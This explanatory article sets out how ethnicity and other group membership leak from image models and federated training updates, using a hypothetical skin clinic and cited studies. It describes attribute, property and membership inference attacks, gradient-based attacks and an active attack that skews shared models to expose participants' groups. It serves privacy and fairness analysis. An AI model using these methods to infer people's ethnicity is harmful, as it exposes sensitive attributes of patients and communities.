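# Inferring Ethnicity and Other Group Membership from Image Training Data: How It Leaks, and What That Means for Privacy and Fairness

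## What can be inferred, about whom, and from what

An image model learns from a collection of example pictures, its training data. When the pictures show people, the collection also contains facts that its owner may never have meant to publish, including people's race, ethnicity, sex and age, which researchers call demographic attributes. Researchers have shown that some of these facts can leak even when the pictures stay with their owner. They can leak through the messages that computers exchange during training, the finished model, the artificial images a model generates, or statistics about the data. In computer security, attempts to infer such facts are called inference attacks, and anyone who makes one is called an attacker, whatever their motive. The first attacks of this kind predate today's image models and aimed to find out whether a given person's DNA was in a pool of genetic data.

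Suppose a skin clinic is in a neighbourhood where one ethnic community is concentrated. The community makes up 10% of the city's population and 95% of the clinic's patients. The clinic has 2,000 photographs of moles and rashes, and it joins nine other clinics in training a lesion classifier, a model that estimates the probability of cancer from a photograph. The task has nothing to do with ethnicity, and the photographs never leave the clinic.

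In *attribute inference*, an attacker who already knows part of a person's record works out a missing attribute, such as a patient's ethnicity. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works with images. The attacker feeds the person's photograph into the model and copies out the embedding, a list of numbers that an inner layer computes. A second classifier, which the attacker has trained on the embeddings of people of known ethnicity, then guesses the person's ethnicity from that list. The paper's example is a model that predicts features such as eye colour from profile pictures and also leaks ethnicity.

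An attacker might also want to know what share of the clinic's photographs shows members of the community. This is *property inference*, which reveals something about the dataset as a whole rather than about any one person. The shares of the different groups are the dataset's composition. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, prefer the name distribution inference, and complain that earlier papers had also called it attribute inference. Because the names vary, it helps to check whether a paper is about inferring facts about a person or a dataset. They define the attack as a game. A trainer flips a coin to decide whether to draw a dataset in which, say, 80% or 50% of the people belong to the group, trains a model on it, and gives the model to the attacker, who guesses which dataset it was. If the attacker answers "80%" for 75 in 100 models that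 really had 80%, and for 35 in 100 that had 50%, the attacker's advantage is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. Blind guessing has an advantage of zero. The usual method is to train many shadow models on data of known composition, then train a classifier to tell them apart.

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The simplest version works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. If the lesion classifier's error on a patient's photograph falls below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the photograph was in the data.

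Patients may have little reason to worry about someone inferring the ethnic composition of their clinic's data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that a general property of a dataset discloses hardly anything about any one person in it. The paper makes an exception for participants whose data concern only one or a few people, such as a smartphone that holds its owner's health measurements. If a mother uses her phone to photograph her own eczema and her children's, the ethnic composition of the phone's data is the ethnicity of one family.

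A fact about a group also reveals something about an individual when nearly everyone in the dataset belongs to that group. Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of a disease. If everyone in the training data has it, learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis, even if the data don't record the disease. The same applies to ethnicity. An attacker who knows nothing else about a neighbour should put the chance that she belongs to the community at 10%, the city's figure. On learning that her photograph was among the clinic's 2,000, the attacker should raise it to 95%. The attacker has to know that the photograph came from this clinic, because membership in the combined data from all ten would reveal much less.

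Domingo-Ferrer cautions that unless a dataset covers a whole population, a person can deny being in it, because the matching record may belong to somebody else with the same age, sex and postcode. This objection is strong for tables but weaker for photographs, because two people rarely have identical photographs. However, an attacker who tests for a particular photograph must already have it, and may learn a good deal just by looking at it.

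### Training, updates and access

The account of training that follows is the standard one, and De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives it at greater length. A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights, which are written together as θ. A loss function L measures how far the model's predictions lie from the right answers. Training looks for values of θ that make the loss small, and it usually does so by gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, and computes the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight went up. It then moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

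θ_new = θ_old − η × (gradient of L at θ_old)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. If raising one weight by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.70 to 0.69, the gradient for that weight is about −1, and with η = 0.1 the weight goes up by 0.1. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Each gradient depends on the pictures in the batch, so each step carries some information about them.

In *federated learning*, the ten clinics train one model without pooling their photographs. A server sends each clinic the current model. Each clinic trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is either its gradients or its changed parameters. The server combines the updates, typically by averaging them, and starts another round. If three clinics' updates would change a weight by +0.10, +0.02 and +0.03, averaging changes that weight in the shared model by +0.05.

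All the clinics start a round from the same model, so when they train with the same settings, their updates differ mainly because their photographs and diagnoses differ. In the basic scheme, the server sees each update separately. Another clinic sees only the combined model, but it can subtract its own contribution. If there are only two clinics, that leaves exactly the other's contribution. De Cristofaro distinguishes passive attackers, who follow the protocol and study what they receive, from active ones, who change how they take part in training to extract more. Suri and Evans note that the participants may well be competitors.

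The attacker's access to the model matters as much as their role in its training. With *black-box* access, the attacker can submit an input, such as a photograph, and see the output, such as "cancer 0.12, benign 0.88". With *white-box* access, the attacker can also read the model's structure and weights, and can therefore compute embeddings and gradients. These terms are not used uniformly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks as assuming full knowledge of the system, including its training data. That suits a worst-case security test, but an attacker seeking to learn about the training data would have nothing left to infer. Black-box claims also need checking, because much of that work assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, as Liu and colleagues observe.

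### Measures of attack, privacy and fairness

Many attacks produce a score, and the *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate true cases from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. If the member's photograph gets the higher score in 80 of 100 pairs of one member and one non-member, the AUC is 0.80. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5, though lower values do occur. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) tested a face recognition model on video of Brazilian politicians and reported AUCs of 1.000 on easy frames, 0.999 on medium ones and 0.440 on hard ones. The last figure is low partly because the paper defines hard frames as those with low measured similarity to the politician's official portrait.

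An attack can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, an attack might flag 80% of the community's members and 10% of everybody else. Among 1,000 residents of the city, 100 of them members, it would flag 80 members and 90 others, so more than half of the people flagged would not belong to the community.

*Differential privacy* is a promise about the training procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible outputs. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

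Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% probability without a patient's photograph in the training data has at most about an 11% probability with it.

What a privacy guarantee protects depends on the unit it covers, which is one photograph in *per-record* privacy and everything one clinic holds in *per-participant* privacy. A per-record guarantee also covers groups of records, but when δ is zero, ε grows in proportion to the number of records. If ε is 0.1 for one photograph, it is 0.3 for a patient with three, so including that patient's photographs can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. That is still a useful guarantee. For a clinic with 2,000 photographs, ε is 200 and the factor is e^200, a number with 87 digits, so the guarantee gives the clinic as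 a whole no meaningful protection. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses other units, from a household down to a single click. Facebook protected single actions in one released dataset because that took significantly less noise than protecting whole users.

Fairness criteria compare a model's behaviour across groups. *Statistical parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions. If the lesion classifier flags 15% of photographs from the community, it must also flag 15% of the others. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A classifier that catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless lesions in both groups satisfies it. The two criteria can conflict. If 20% of the community's photographs show cancer and 10% of the others do, that classifier flags 22% of the community's photographs and 13.5% of the others, which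 violates statistical parity. Checking either criterion requires knowing, or estimating, who belongs to which group.

### What a race or ethnicity label is

That knowledge comes from labels, and so does every figure for an attack's success. If an attack is reported to infer ethnicity with 85% accuracy, its guesses matched 85% of the labels that a person or program had attached to the pictures.

Some labels come from the people themselves. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, collected skin photographs from internet users in the United States and let them select as many racial and ethnic groups as they liked. About half gave demographic information, and even that is unusual because dermatology datasets seldom record race at all. Self-description depends on the categories offered. Diano and colleagues use the official declarations of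 Brazilian politicians, which include *parda*, a category that covers 45.3% of Brazil's population and has no direct US or European equivalent. It is based on appearance and social perception, so two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories. Electoral quotas and public funding may also influence what a politician declares.

A real clinic would probably use its medical records to determine its racial composition, but these can be inaccurate. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the records. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78% across three health systems, which offered between 6 and 49 racial categories. After the researchers merged categories, agreement rose to between 79%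 and 88%. Parents confirmed at least 97% of the records that described a child as Black, but the records identified only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents called them Black. Some errors may occur because staff feel awkward about asking and enter their best guess. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a similar result by Klinger and colleagues, in which records identified 70.9% of the patients who described themselves as Black. A clinic that computed its composition from such records could easily get it wrong, and an attack that correctly estimated the true share would then look mistaken.

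The racial labels in face datasets usually come from annotators who judge by looking at the picture. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether different datasets apply the same labels in the same way. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets that share the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, then used each classifier to label the faces in the other three. The classifiers matched the labels on 81% to 93% of held-out faces from their own dataset, and on 72% to 81%, on average, of faces from the other three. Agreement among the four classifiers varied widely by ethnic group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, it was 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.35 for Balochi faces. Each of these samples had only a few dozen faces, so the exact values are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large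 gap.

Labels assigned by software inherit these problems. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) infers race from official photographs partly with FairFace, a classifier trained on one of the four datasets that Khan and Fu compared. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of web images, builds its set of examples by having three AI models label each person and keeping a label only when all three agree with a racial or ethnic term in the image's caption. This rule removes noise, but it presumably also removes people whose appearance is ambiguous, which would make an attack easier on the remaining examples than in the real world.

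Dermatology datasets often record skin type or skin tone rather than ethnicity, and these labels are also judgements. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) compared human ratings with measured skin colour. After adjusting for measured colour, it found that White subjects rated by Black raters scored about 2.4 steps lower on a ten-point scale than Black subjects rated by White raters. Ward and colleagues had annotators in the United States and India rate the same photographs and got different distributions of ratings. Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 clinical skin images, has competing sets of skin-type labels from two labelling companies, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) runs part of its analysis on both because an audit had found inconsistencies. An attack that detects skin tone has therefore not detected ethnicity,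 even though dark skin and membership of the community may overlap heavily at the clinic in the example.

### What an attacker could have guessed anyway

An attack shows that a model leaks information only if it is more accurate than the guesses an attacker could make without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that published attacks often failed this test. Imputation means filling in missing values from known ones. On Texas hospital records, always guessing the more common ethnicity was right 72% of the time. The best of the black-box attacks they compared was right 74% of the time, and several did worse than the constant guess.

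They then set a harder and more realistic task, in which the attacker must name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what percentage of those 100 were Hispanic, for each number of similar records the attacker already held.

| Records already held | Without the model | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
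| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model gave the well-informed attacker almost no advantage, since the differences in the top row are within the margin of error. For the attacker with 50 records, white-box access doubled the success rate. Much of what such an attacker learns is how ethnicity correlates with other attributes in the population. This knowledge applies about as well to people who were never in the training data, so a patient would get little protection from keeping her record out. These results come from tables of hospital data, but the comparison also holds for photographs.

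For photographs, a further baseline is how accurately an attacker could infer ethnicity from the picture alone. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed with the labels of unfamiliar datasets roughly three-quarters of the time, using only the face. If an attacker has portraits of patients and infers their ethnicity with 75% accuracy after consulting the lesion classifier, the classifier may have contributed nothing. A close-up of a mole on a forearm reveals less about ethnicity, so the same accuracy there would be stronger evidence that the classifier leaks information.

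The baseline for inferring composition is public population figures. Anyone can look up the clinic's address and the census figures for its district. If the community makes up 70% of local residents in the census, an attack that returns "about 70%" reveals nothing new, while one that reliably returned 95% would reveal something about the clinic.

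## Why image models encode race and ethnicity without being asked to

The lesion classifier never receives a patient's ethnicity, and it outputs only a probability of cancer. It processes the photograph through many layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called features. Early layers usually respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to larger patterns. Training shapes these features to help with the task, but nothing prevents them from also separating people by group.

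Image models encode race and ethnicity partly because different tasks need the same raw measurements. To find the border of a mole, a network has to compare the mole with the skin around it, so some of its features will track skin colour. Group membership can also correlate with the label. If cancer is more common in photographs from one community than in the rest of the training data, a feature that indicates membership improves the predictions slightly, and training will tend to strengthen it.

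Differences in equipment can have the same effect. Suppose the clinic's camera gives its photographs a bluish tint. The other nine clinics' cameras don't, and each of those clinics has 2,000 photographs, 5% of them from the community. Across all ten clinics, a feature that detects only the tint would separate members of the community from everyone else with an AUC of 0.84, even though it measures nothing about skin.

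### Overlearning in face classifiers

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) call a model's tendency to learn sensitive attributes that its task doesn't require "overlearning". They trained a small network to label faces as male or female, using a public set of about 23,000 images. They then trained a second classifier to predict race from the features that one of the network's last layers computed for other faces. It was right for 62% of the faces, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. A correlation between race and gender probably doesn't explain this result, because the two were almost unrelated in the data (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1).

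A better explanation is that predicting gender and predicting race rely on some of the same measurements of a face. Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained to predict race, and found that their lower layers computed very similar features, which formed very early in training. They suggest that this overlearning helps to explain why the updates sent during training leak information, as Melis and colleagues had found. Overlearning also makes it easier for an attacker to build a race classifier. When only 2% as many labelled faces as in the original training set were available, adapting the gender network produced a race classifier 4.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch, though the advantage was mostly smaller with more data.

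### Race in medical images

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, using three collections of chest X-rays with 53,000 to 91,000 patients each. The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks trained to tell Black from White patients reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

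Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation of how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. However, the AUC was only 0.75 when the training data had equal rates of disease across groups. Disease may therefore matter more than the test on diagnoses suggests, although equalizing the rates may also have left fewer images to train on.

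These networks were trained to predict race, so the results show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a diagnostic model encodes it. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested for this by training a network to detect disease, freezing its weights, and replacing its final layer with one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

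Sutariya and Petersen (2026) ran a more careful version of this test in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* and found much less information about race. They also froze a disease classifier trained on X-rays from the same Boston hospital, but could predict race from its features with an AUC of only 0.64. They used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and they balanced the test set so that disease labels would reveal little about race. They don't isolate which of these choices lowered the AUC, but they cite a reason to exclude side views. A 2024 study by Lotter found that technical factors such as view position are major contributors to race detection. If a hospital takes one kind of view more often for one group, a network can use the view to help predict the group.

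Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from a second hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Cropping made no difference at the first hospital.

Models can also identify race from x-rays with the anatomy removed. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, and Sutariya and Petersen report that this was enough to identify race. Shades of grey depend on both the patient's body and the machine's settings, so the result doesn't settle which of them reveals race.

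Heart ultrasound provides the clearest demonstration of confounding. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on about 100,000 videos from one health system and tested them on videos from another. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then varied how closely race and sex overlapped in the data. When White and non-White patients had the same proportion of men, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for sex, as the data approached the extreme where all the White patients were men and all the others were women, because a network that detects sex would then appear to detect race. Confounding probably doesn't fully explain the chest X-ray results, where the known confounders predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, though unrecorded ones could add to that.

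Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, predicted race from the chest X-ray embeddings of three foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The AUC was 0.78 for RAD-DINO, a radiology model; 0.76 for DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs; and 0.68 for BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model. A model evidently does not need medical training to encode race. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that their disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday images.

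Other kinds of medical image also contain information about race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) cites earlier work in which features learned for classifying breast and lung cancers retained information about patients' race. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports predicting race from black-and-white maps of babies' retinal blood vessels, so pigment is not essential even in photographs of the eye.

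### Leaks about the people a model recognizes

In all these experiments, someone supplies a picture and learns about the person in it. *Image Classifiers Leak Sensitive Attributes About Their Classes* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack that needs no picture of its target. It works on face recognition models, which output a score for each person they can recognize, and the attacker needs only black-box access.

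The attacker starts with photographs of strangers and uses an image generator to make four versions of each, in which the person appears Asian, Black, Indian or White. A separate classifier checks the versions, and the attacker discards any set that fails. The attacker then submits the remaining sets to the model and notes which version gets the highest score for the target. If the four versions of one stranger score 0.2, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the Black category gains the difference between the top two scores, 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the other categories gain nothing. After 300 sets, the attacker guesses the category with the largest total. The method works because the model gives higher scores to faces that resemble the target's training pictures, and racial appearance is part of that resemblance.

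When models were trained to recognize 400 celebrities, 100 from each of four racial categories, the attack correctly guessed the race of 84% of them, compared with 25% for random guessing. This figure may overstate the attack's accuracy, because the racial labels came from the FairFace classifier rather than from the celebrities, the same classifier checked the generated images, and the researchers removed photographs with inconsistent labels. Making a model more secure in another respect can also worsen the leak. For example, training models to resist tiny malicious changes to their input images raised the accuracy of gender inference from 93% to 97%.

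### Why removing the attribute often fails

An obvious remedy is to train the network to hide the attribute, which researchers call censoring. In a common version, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict race from the features while the main network trains to minimize

(loss on the main task) − γ × (adversary's loss)

The main network is therefore rewarded when the adversary fails, and γ sets the weight of that reward. When Song and Shmatikov applied this to their gender classifier, the accuracy of race inference fell from 62% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on gender. They then attacked the censored features by training another network to convert them into those of an ordinary, uncensored model, and race inference recovered to 59%. Increasing γ didn't help, and for these faces it made race easier to infer.

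A different method, which limits how much information of any kind the features carry, also reduced race inference to 53%. It resisted translation better, with only one point recovered, but accuracy on gender fell by about two points. Both methods protect only the layer the developer censors, so an attacker who can read earlier layers may find the information there. In another of Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers, applying the strongest censoring they tried to the first layer lowered accuracy on the main task by 45 points. Censoring also requires a list of attributes to hide and training examples of each.

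A newer technique, LEACE, edits the features after training so that no weighted sum of them predicts the attribute, but more complicated combinations may still predict it. For example, if two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they match for members of one group and differ for members of the other, any weighted sum of the two has an AUC of exactly 0.5, but their product identifies the group every time. Askari and Golnari found that LEACE cut the AUC for race in RAD-DINO's embeddings from 0.80 to 0.54 for a classifier based on weighted sums, but only from 0.80 to 0.67 for a small neural network. For age, the erasure can be almost useless. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tested LEACE on a model of retinal photographs, and a small network's AUC for telling whether patients were over 60 only fell from 0.722 to 0.721.

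### Decoded, used and revealed

The fact that race can be decoded from a model's features does not imply that the model uses race in its predictions or that it reveals the racial composition of its training data.

Suppose the last layer of the lesion classifier receives two features. One measures how irregular the mole's border is, and the other perfectly separates community members from everyone else. If the last layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, anyone who reads the features can still decode membership, but the predicted probability of cancer doesn't depend on that feature. DINOv2 is a real example, since its embeddings of X-rays encode race although the model makes no diagnoses.

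Whether a diagnostic layer uses an attribute encoded in the model's features depends heavily on the data. Sharma tested this on retinal datasets, which record age and sex but not ethnicity, by removing age and sex from the features, retraining a disease classifier, and measuring how much accuracy it lost. On one set of glaucoma photographs, DINOv2's features explained 34% of the variation in age, and those of RETFound, a retinal model, explained 65%. Yet removing age and sex lowered AUC more for DINOv2 (by 0.090) than for RETFound (by 0.057). The healthy patients in that dataset were younger than the diseased ones. When Sharma compared diseased and healthy patients of similar age, the loss disappeared, which suggests that the classifiers had been using age as a shortcut.

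MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) describes research by Yang, Zhang and colleagues in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. This makes it plausible that models use the demographic information they encode, but a correlation across models can't establish it. Askari and Golnari tested this more directly by erasing race, sex and age from the embeddings. They measured the gap between Black and White patients in how often the classifier called sick people healthy. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed, from 10.6 to 9.6 percentage points. With BiomedCLIP, it fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

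Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tested them on faces of all four. Race inference was 62.0% accurate for the model trained only on White faces, 62.0% for Black, 60.9% for Asian and 60.8% for Indian. These accuracies are so similar that an attacker could learn little from them about the racial composition of each training set. The features describe whichever face the attacker submits. The composition might still leak in some other way, but the attacker would have to find behaviour that changes with the training data.

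In the chest X-ray models that Askari and Golnari tested, patients whose race was easier to decode were also no easier to identify as members of the training data. After adjustment for other factors, the correlation between the two was never stronger than 0.035 in either direction.

The attack on face recognition models reveals something about the training data because each of the model's scores corresponds to a person whose photographs were in that data. An attacker who repeated the attack for everyone the model recognizes could tally the guesses to roughly estimate the data's ethnic composition.

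## Reading a participant's group from model updates

The updates that the ten clinics send while training their lesion classifier can reveal ethnicity, because any feature that separates people by group also affects the gradients of the weights attached to it.

The last layer of the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of cancer. With the usual loss for yes-or-no tasks, the gradient for one weight on one photograph is

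(predicted probability − label) × feature value

The label is 1 for cancer and 0 for a harmless lesion, and the part in brackets is the model's error. Suppose one feature is 1 for members of the community and 0 for everyone else. A batch contains four photographs of members. Three have label 1, one has label 0, and the model predicts 0.5 for all four. The errors are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the mean gradient for the feature's weight is −1.0 ÷ 4 = −0.25. If nobody in the batch belonged to the community, the feature would be 0 for every photograph, and the gradient would also be 0. An attacker who knows which weight to look at can tell the two batches apart using its gradient alone.

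This fails if two of the four photographs have label 1 and two have label 0, because the errors then cancel and the gradient is 0 for both batches. The attacker can get around this by looking at all the layers, since other layers have related features that vary in strength between photographs. If the strength of one such feature were 1.0 and 0.8 for the two cancers and 0.6 and 0.4 for the two harmless lesions, the same errors would give a mean gradient of −0.1. Exact cancellation is also less common in larger batches, and happens about 14% of the time with 32 photographs and labels as random as coin flips.

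Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, attacked each layer's gradients separately. In two convolutional networks trained on faces, the first fully connected layer, which combines the local patterns found by earlier layers, leaked the most, whether the attacker was inferring age, gender or hair. This is probably because its gradients are the error multiplied by features that still describe many aspects of the face, before the last layers narrow them to what the task needs.

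### The attack on face classifiers

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces an attack that one participant can use against another. The attacker needs some images labelled for the attribute they want to infer, such as photographs of strangers labelled by race. In each round, the attacker downloads the shared model and computes its gradients on batches of these images, some with members of the group and some without. The attacker then trains a separate classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.

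To use this classifier, the attacker subtracts their own contribution from the latest change in the shared model and feeds in the remainder. The classifier scores the remainder between 0 and 1, and the attacker averages these scores over many rounds to get a score for a participant's whole dataset. The attack takes little computation because it needs gradients rather than shadow models. Training the second classifier took less than a minute on average, without a graphics processor.

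The main test used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 small photographs of 5,749 people. Two participants each held half of the images and trained a small network together. The table shows how well one participant, the attacker, could identify the other's batches of Black or Asian faces. The correlations are between the race label and the label the shared model was learning to predict.

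| Task of the shared model | AUC, Black | Correlation | AUC, Asian | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | −0.005 | 0.93 | −0.018 |
| Smiling | 1.00 | 0.062 | 0.93 | 0.047 |
| Age | 1.00 | −0.084 | 0.97 | −0.078 |
| Eyewear | 1.00 | 0.034 | 0.91 | −0.119 |

The correlations are so weak that race would hardly have helped the model with any of these tasks. When Melis and colleagues plotted the features of the gender classifier, the faces grouped by race in the lower layers and by gender only near the top. Song and Shmatikov later measured this overlearning in finished models.

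Two conditions made the attack easier. There were only two participants, so the attacker saw the target's update without any others mixed in. The batches were also unusually clear-cut, because half of the target's batches contained only members of the group and the other half contained none. At the clinic where 95% of patients belong to the community, about 19% of random batches of 32 images, the size used in the test, would contain only members. At a clinic whose patients match the city's 10%, almost none would, and about 97% would contain both members and non-members. The test included no mixed batches of this kind.

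Melis and colleagues tested mixed batches for recognizing a particular person rather than a race. They trained a gender classifier on photographs of celebrities and tried to detect five of the celebrities. When half the photographs in a batch showed the person, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five.

### Ethnicity from an age classifier

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for ethnicity with a different set of faces. The model sorted faces into three age groups, and the attacker tried to infer whether a batch of 16 faces was White, Black, Asian or Indian. With 1,000 labelled images and gradients from several rounds, the attacker reached an average AUC of 0.92.

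In another test, with mixed batches, the attacker had to place the share of faces with the target ethnicity in one of six ranges, from none to 80–100%. The AUC was 0.77 with batches of 128 faces. An attacker can therefore use gradients to estimate roughly how much of a batch belongs to a group, as well as to detect that the group is present. The attacker in this test still had the advantage of seeing each batch's gradient on its own, with no other participant's data mixed in.

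Li and colleagues combine evidence from several rounds using Bayes' rule. Suppose the attacker at first considers two compositions equally likely, and each of three rounds on its own would make the same one 70% likely. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. After three rounds the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, but the same photographs can recur, so the attacker may become overconfident.

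More rounds don't always help the attacker. Gradients shrink as the model's errors shrink, which makes differences between groups harder to detect. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on census records, an attacker with only 100 labelled records did no better with ten rounds than with five.

Averaging over more photographs makes a participant's group easier to infer when nearly all the photographs show members of that group. In the example above, random variation from sources such as lighting and camera angle averages out as the batch grows, but the average gradient stays near −0.25 as long as three-quarters of the labels are 1. In Li and colleagues' tests on census records, a larger batch of people of the same gender made that gender easier to infer. A clinic with 95% of its patients from one community would have the same problem.

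### Active attackers and changes over time

Unlike the passive attackers described so far, an active attacker can make the shared model leak more. The attacker gives their own copy of the model a second output that predicts the group, trains the copy on both the original task and this prediction, and sends the resulting update to the server. This pushes the shared model towards features that separate the group more clearly, so the other participants' later gradients reveal more about it. The attacker's messages have the normal format, so a server that checks only the format will not notice the attack.

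Melis and colleagues tested the active attack by using it to detect a particular celebrity in a batch where half the photographs showed that person. The AUC rose as the attacker gave more weight to the second task. They didn't test the attack on race, but the mechanism is the same.

An attacker who watches every round can also see when an attribute appears in the training data. In another test, the shared model learned to detect young adults in photographs from online albums, while the attacker tried to infer whether the people in a picture were all of the same gender. Such pictures appeared only between iterations 500 and 1,500 of 2,500, and the attacker's scores rose at the start of that period and fell at the end. In a further test, a new participant joined after 250 rounds with photographs of a particular person, and the attack began to detect that person almost immediately.

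Timing can make a leak more informative. If the scores for the community jump when a clinic joins, the other participants can guess that the clinic's patients caused it. If the scores jump later, the attacker may learn that the clinic has recently started to serve a new group, such as the residents of a nearby refugee centre, even though census figures for the district would not reveal this.

### More participants dilute the leak

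With more than two participants, subtracting the attacker's contribution leaves a mixture of everyone else's updates. Suppose the attacker is one of the other nine clinics, each with 2,000 photographs, 5% of which show members of the community. The remaining updates come from 18,000 photographs, including 1,900 of members from the target clinic and 800 from the other eight clinics. Only 15% of these photographs show members, compared with 95% at the target clinic.

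Melis and colleagues measured this dilution with 4 to 30 participants, again using the gender classifier on LFW and trying to detect Black faces. The AUC fell to about 0.8 with 12 participants and lower with more. Even this test favoured the attacker, because only the attacker and the target had any images of Black people. In a real federation, several participants would probably have some, and the attacker would have to detect a difference in how many they had.

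The decline occurs because, when only one participant belongs to the group, adding others increases the random variation in the total but leaves the signal unchanged. The variation grows in proportion to the square root of the number of other participants, assuming that their updates vary independently and by similar amounts. On this basis, an AUC of 0.8 with 12 participants would fall to roughly 0.54 with 1,000, which is barely better than guessing.

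In the tests above, each participant sent the gradient from one batch at a time. In federated averaging, the more common scheme, participants train on all their data before sending the changed model. Melis and colleagues tested this scheme with three and five participants, one of whom had a particular person in 80% of their photographs. The attack detected two of the faces tried but missed two others. Melis and colleagues suggest that inference will fail when the model doesn't internally separate the features associated with an attribute.

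The size of a federation depends a good deal on who takes part. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, distinguish federations of devices, such as phones, from federations of organizations, such as hospitals. In a phone federation, the case Domingo-Ferrer worries about, an update could reveal the owner's ethnicity, but updates from thousands or millions of other phones may dilute it. A hospital's update describes a group of patients rather than one person, and a patient's records may be spread over several hospitals, but the federation may have only a handful of participants, so each update is diluted much less.

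Dilution doesn't protect against the server, which in the basic scheme receives each update separately. A server used to infer group membership would be in the same position as the attacker in the two-party experiment, however many clinics took part.

### Hiding updates from the server

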